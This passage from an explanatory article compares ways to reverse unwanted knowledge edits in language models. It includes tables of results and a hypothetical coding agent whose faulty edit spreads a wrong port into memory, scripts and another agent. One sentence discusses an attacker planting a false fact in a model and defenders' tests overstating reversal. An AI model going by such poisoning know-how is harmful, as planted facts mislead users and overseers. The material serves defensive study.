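| Deleting the dominant part | 21 | 95 | 4 | 99 |
| Re-editing | 85 | 85 | 47 | 99 |
| Selective reversal | 74 | 96 | 77 | 97 |

Neither of the last two methods is better on both datasets. On CounterFact, re-editing preserves more of the wanted edits but reverses fewer of the unwanted ones. On ZsRE, it damages over half of the wanted edits, which Jiang and colleagues attribute partly to subjects that appear in more than one ZsRE fact. Each average comes from only two runs, and the two re-editing runs on ZsRE differed by about 26 percentage points on the kept facts.

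For a single unwanted edit, re-editing is probably the better choice. When Jiang and colleagues reversed one CounterFact edit at a time in GPT-J, re-editing left 99.3 per cent of the kept answers unchanged, compared with 93.2 per cent for selective reversal. Re-editing restored the original answer slightly less often, in 77 per cent of cases compared with 81 per cent for selective reversal. When re-editing, an engineer who remembers the old port can also use it as the target instead of relying on the reference model.

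The reversal was less complete when the prompt used the same wording as the original edit. On those prompts, GPT-2 XL returned to its original answer for 59 per cent of the reversed CounterFact facts, compared with 96 per cent on the paraphrases used in training. Llama 3 did so for 46 per cent. An attacker who planted a false fact would know the original wording, so good results on the defender's paraphrases could give a false sense of safety.

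The training target also limits the results of selective reversal, which learns to imitate a model with the whole dominant part deleted. After MEMIT edits to GPT-J on CounterFact, that deletion recovered the original answer for only 40 per cent of the reversed facts, up from 35 per cent before any reversal. Selective reversal also reached 40 per cent.

The method also depends on a correct list of edited facts. If the list includes a detector's false alarms, the method will try to "reverse" facts that nobody edited.

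### More edits, more overlap

Jiang and colleagues repeated the test after 1,000 edits, again reversing 50 at once. They left out ROME because it performs poorly with that many edits, but they included SimIE. These are the results of selective reversal for GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, in per cent:

| Editing method | Kept, after 100 edits | Kept, after 1,000 edits | Reversed, after 100 edits | Reversed, after 1,000 edits |
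|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimIE | 73 | 36 | 98 | 92 |
| MEMIT | 84 | 61 | 82 | 79 |
| AlphaEdit | 84 | 76 | 84 | 80 |

The unwanted edits were almost as easy to reverse as before, but more of the wanted ones disappeared with them. This is probably because a matrix has a fixed number of terms, so a thousand edits must share them more than a hundred do, and weakening an entry for one fact then affects others. On Llama 3 with 1,000 MEMIT edits, selective reversal mostly failed, with 28 per cent agreement on the kept facts and 30 per cent on the reversed ones. Re-editing left the kept facts intact but didn't reverse any of the others.

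These limits make a log of edits more valuable as edits accumulate. Someone with the old weights and a list of the edit requests can remove one edit from a thousand by restoring those weights and making the other 999 edits again, which takes computing time but no guesswork.

### Weights, behaviour and history

Undoing an edit can mean restoring the system's weights, its behaviour, or its history. The weights are restored if every number is the same as before, which engineers can confirm with a hash. The behaviour is restored if the system responds as it did before, which they can test only on a sample of inputs. Selective reversal aims to restore behaviour and leaves the model with weights it has never had before. Restoring the history would mean removing every effect of what the system did while edited, which engineers can rarely do once the system has been in use.

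Suppose engineers edit the weights of a coding agent so that it gives 9090 as the test server's port. The edit has poor locality, and the agent now also gives 9090 for the production server, which is still on 8080. Nobody notices for two days. In that time, the agent does five things:

- It saves the memory record "production server: port 9090".
- It fails to connect to that port and saves a second record, "the production server is often down".
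- It changes the port in a deployment script.
- It sends the port to another team's agent, which saves it in its own store.
- It saves a correct and useful note about a test that fails on Windows.

On the third day, the engineers restore the old weights and the hash matches. They ask the model for the production server's port, with no memory loaded, and it answers 8080. Then a user asks the agent the same question. The harness loads the first record into the context and the restored model answers 9090, so restoring the weights has not restored the agent's behaviour.

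The engineers search the store for "9090" and delete the first record. The second record doesn't mention a port, so the search misses it and the agent keeps warning users about an unreliable server. The engineers could instead restore a snapshot of the whole memory store, but that would also delete the useful note about Windows. This is the same trade-off as deleting the largest terms of a matrix, except that people can read the records and choose between them.

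The choice is much easier if the store tracks where each record came from, including which version of the model wrote it. The engineers can then list everything the edited version wrote in those two days and set it aside for review. The second record would be on this list, with a link to the failed connection that led to it.

| What the agent left behind | Does restoring the weights remove it? | What the engineers can do |
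|---|---|---|
| Two false memory records | No | Find them by model version and delete them |
| The useful note | No | Keep it after review |
| The changed deployment script | No | Revert it in version control, then deploy again |
| The message to the other team's agent | No | Send a correction and ask for the copied record's removal |

The message is the hardest to deal with, because the engineers don't control the other team's store. The other agent may have merged the port number into a summary or passed it to a third agent. If its team changed a firewall rule because of the message, a correction can prompt them to change it back, but it can't undo a failed deployment or recover the hours people spent looking for the cause.
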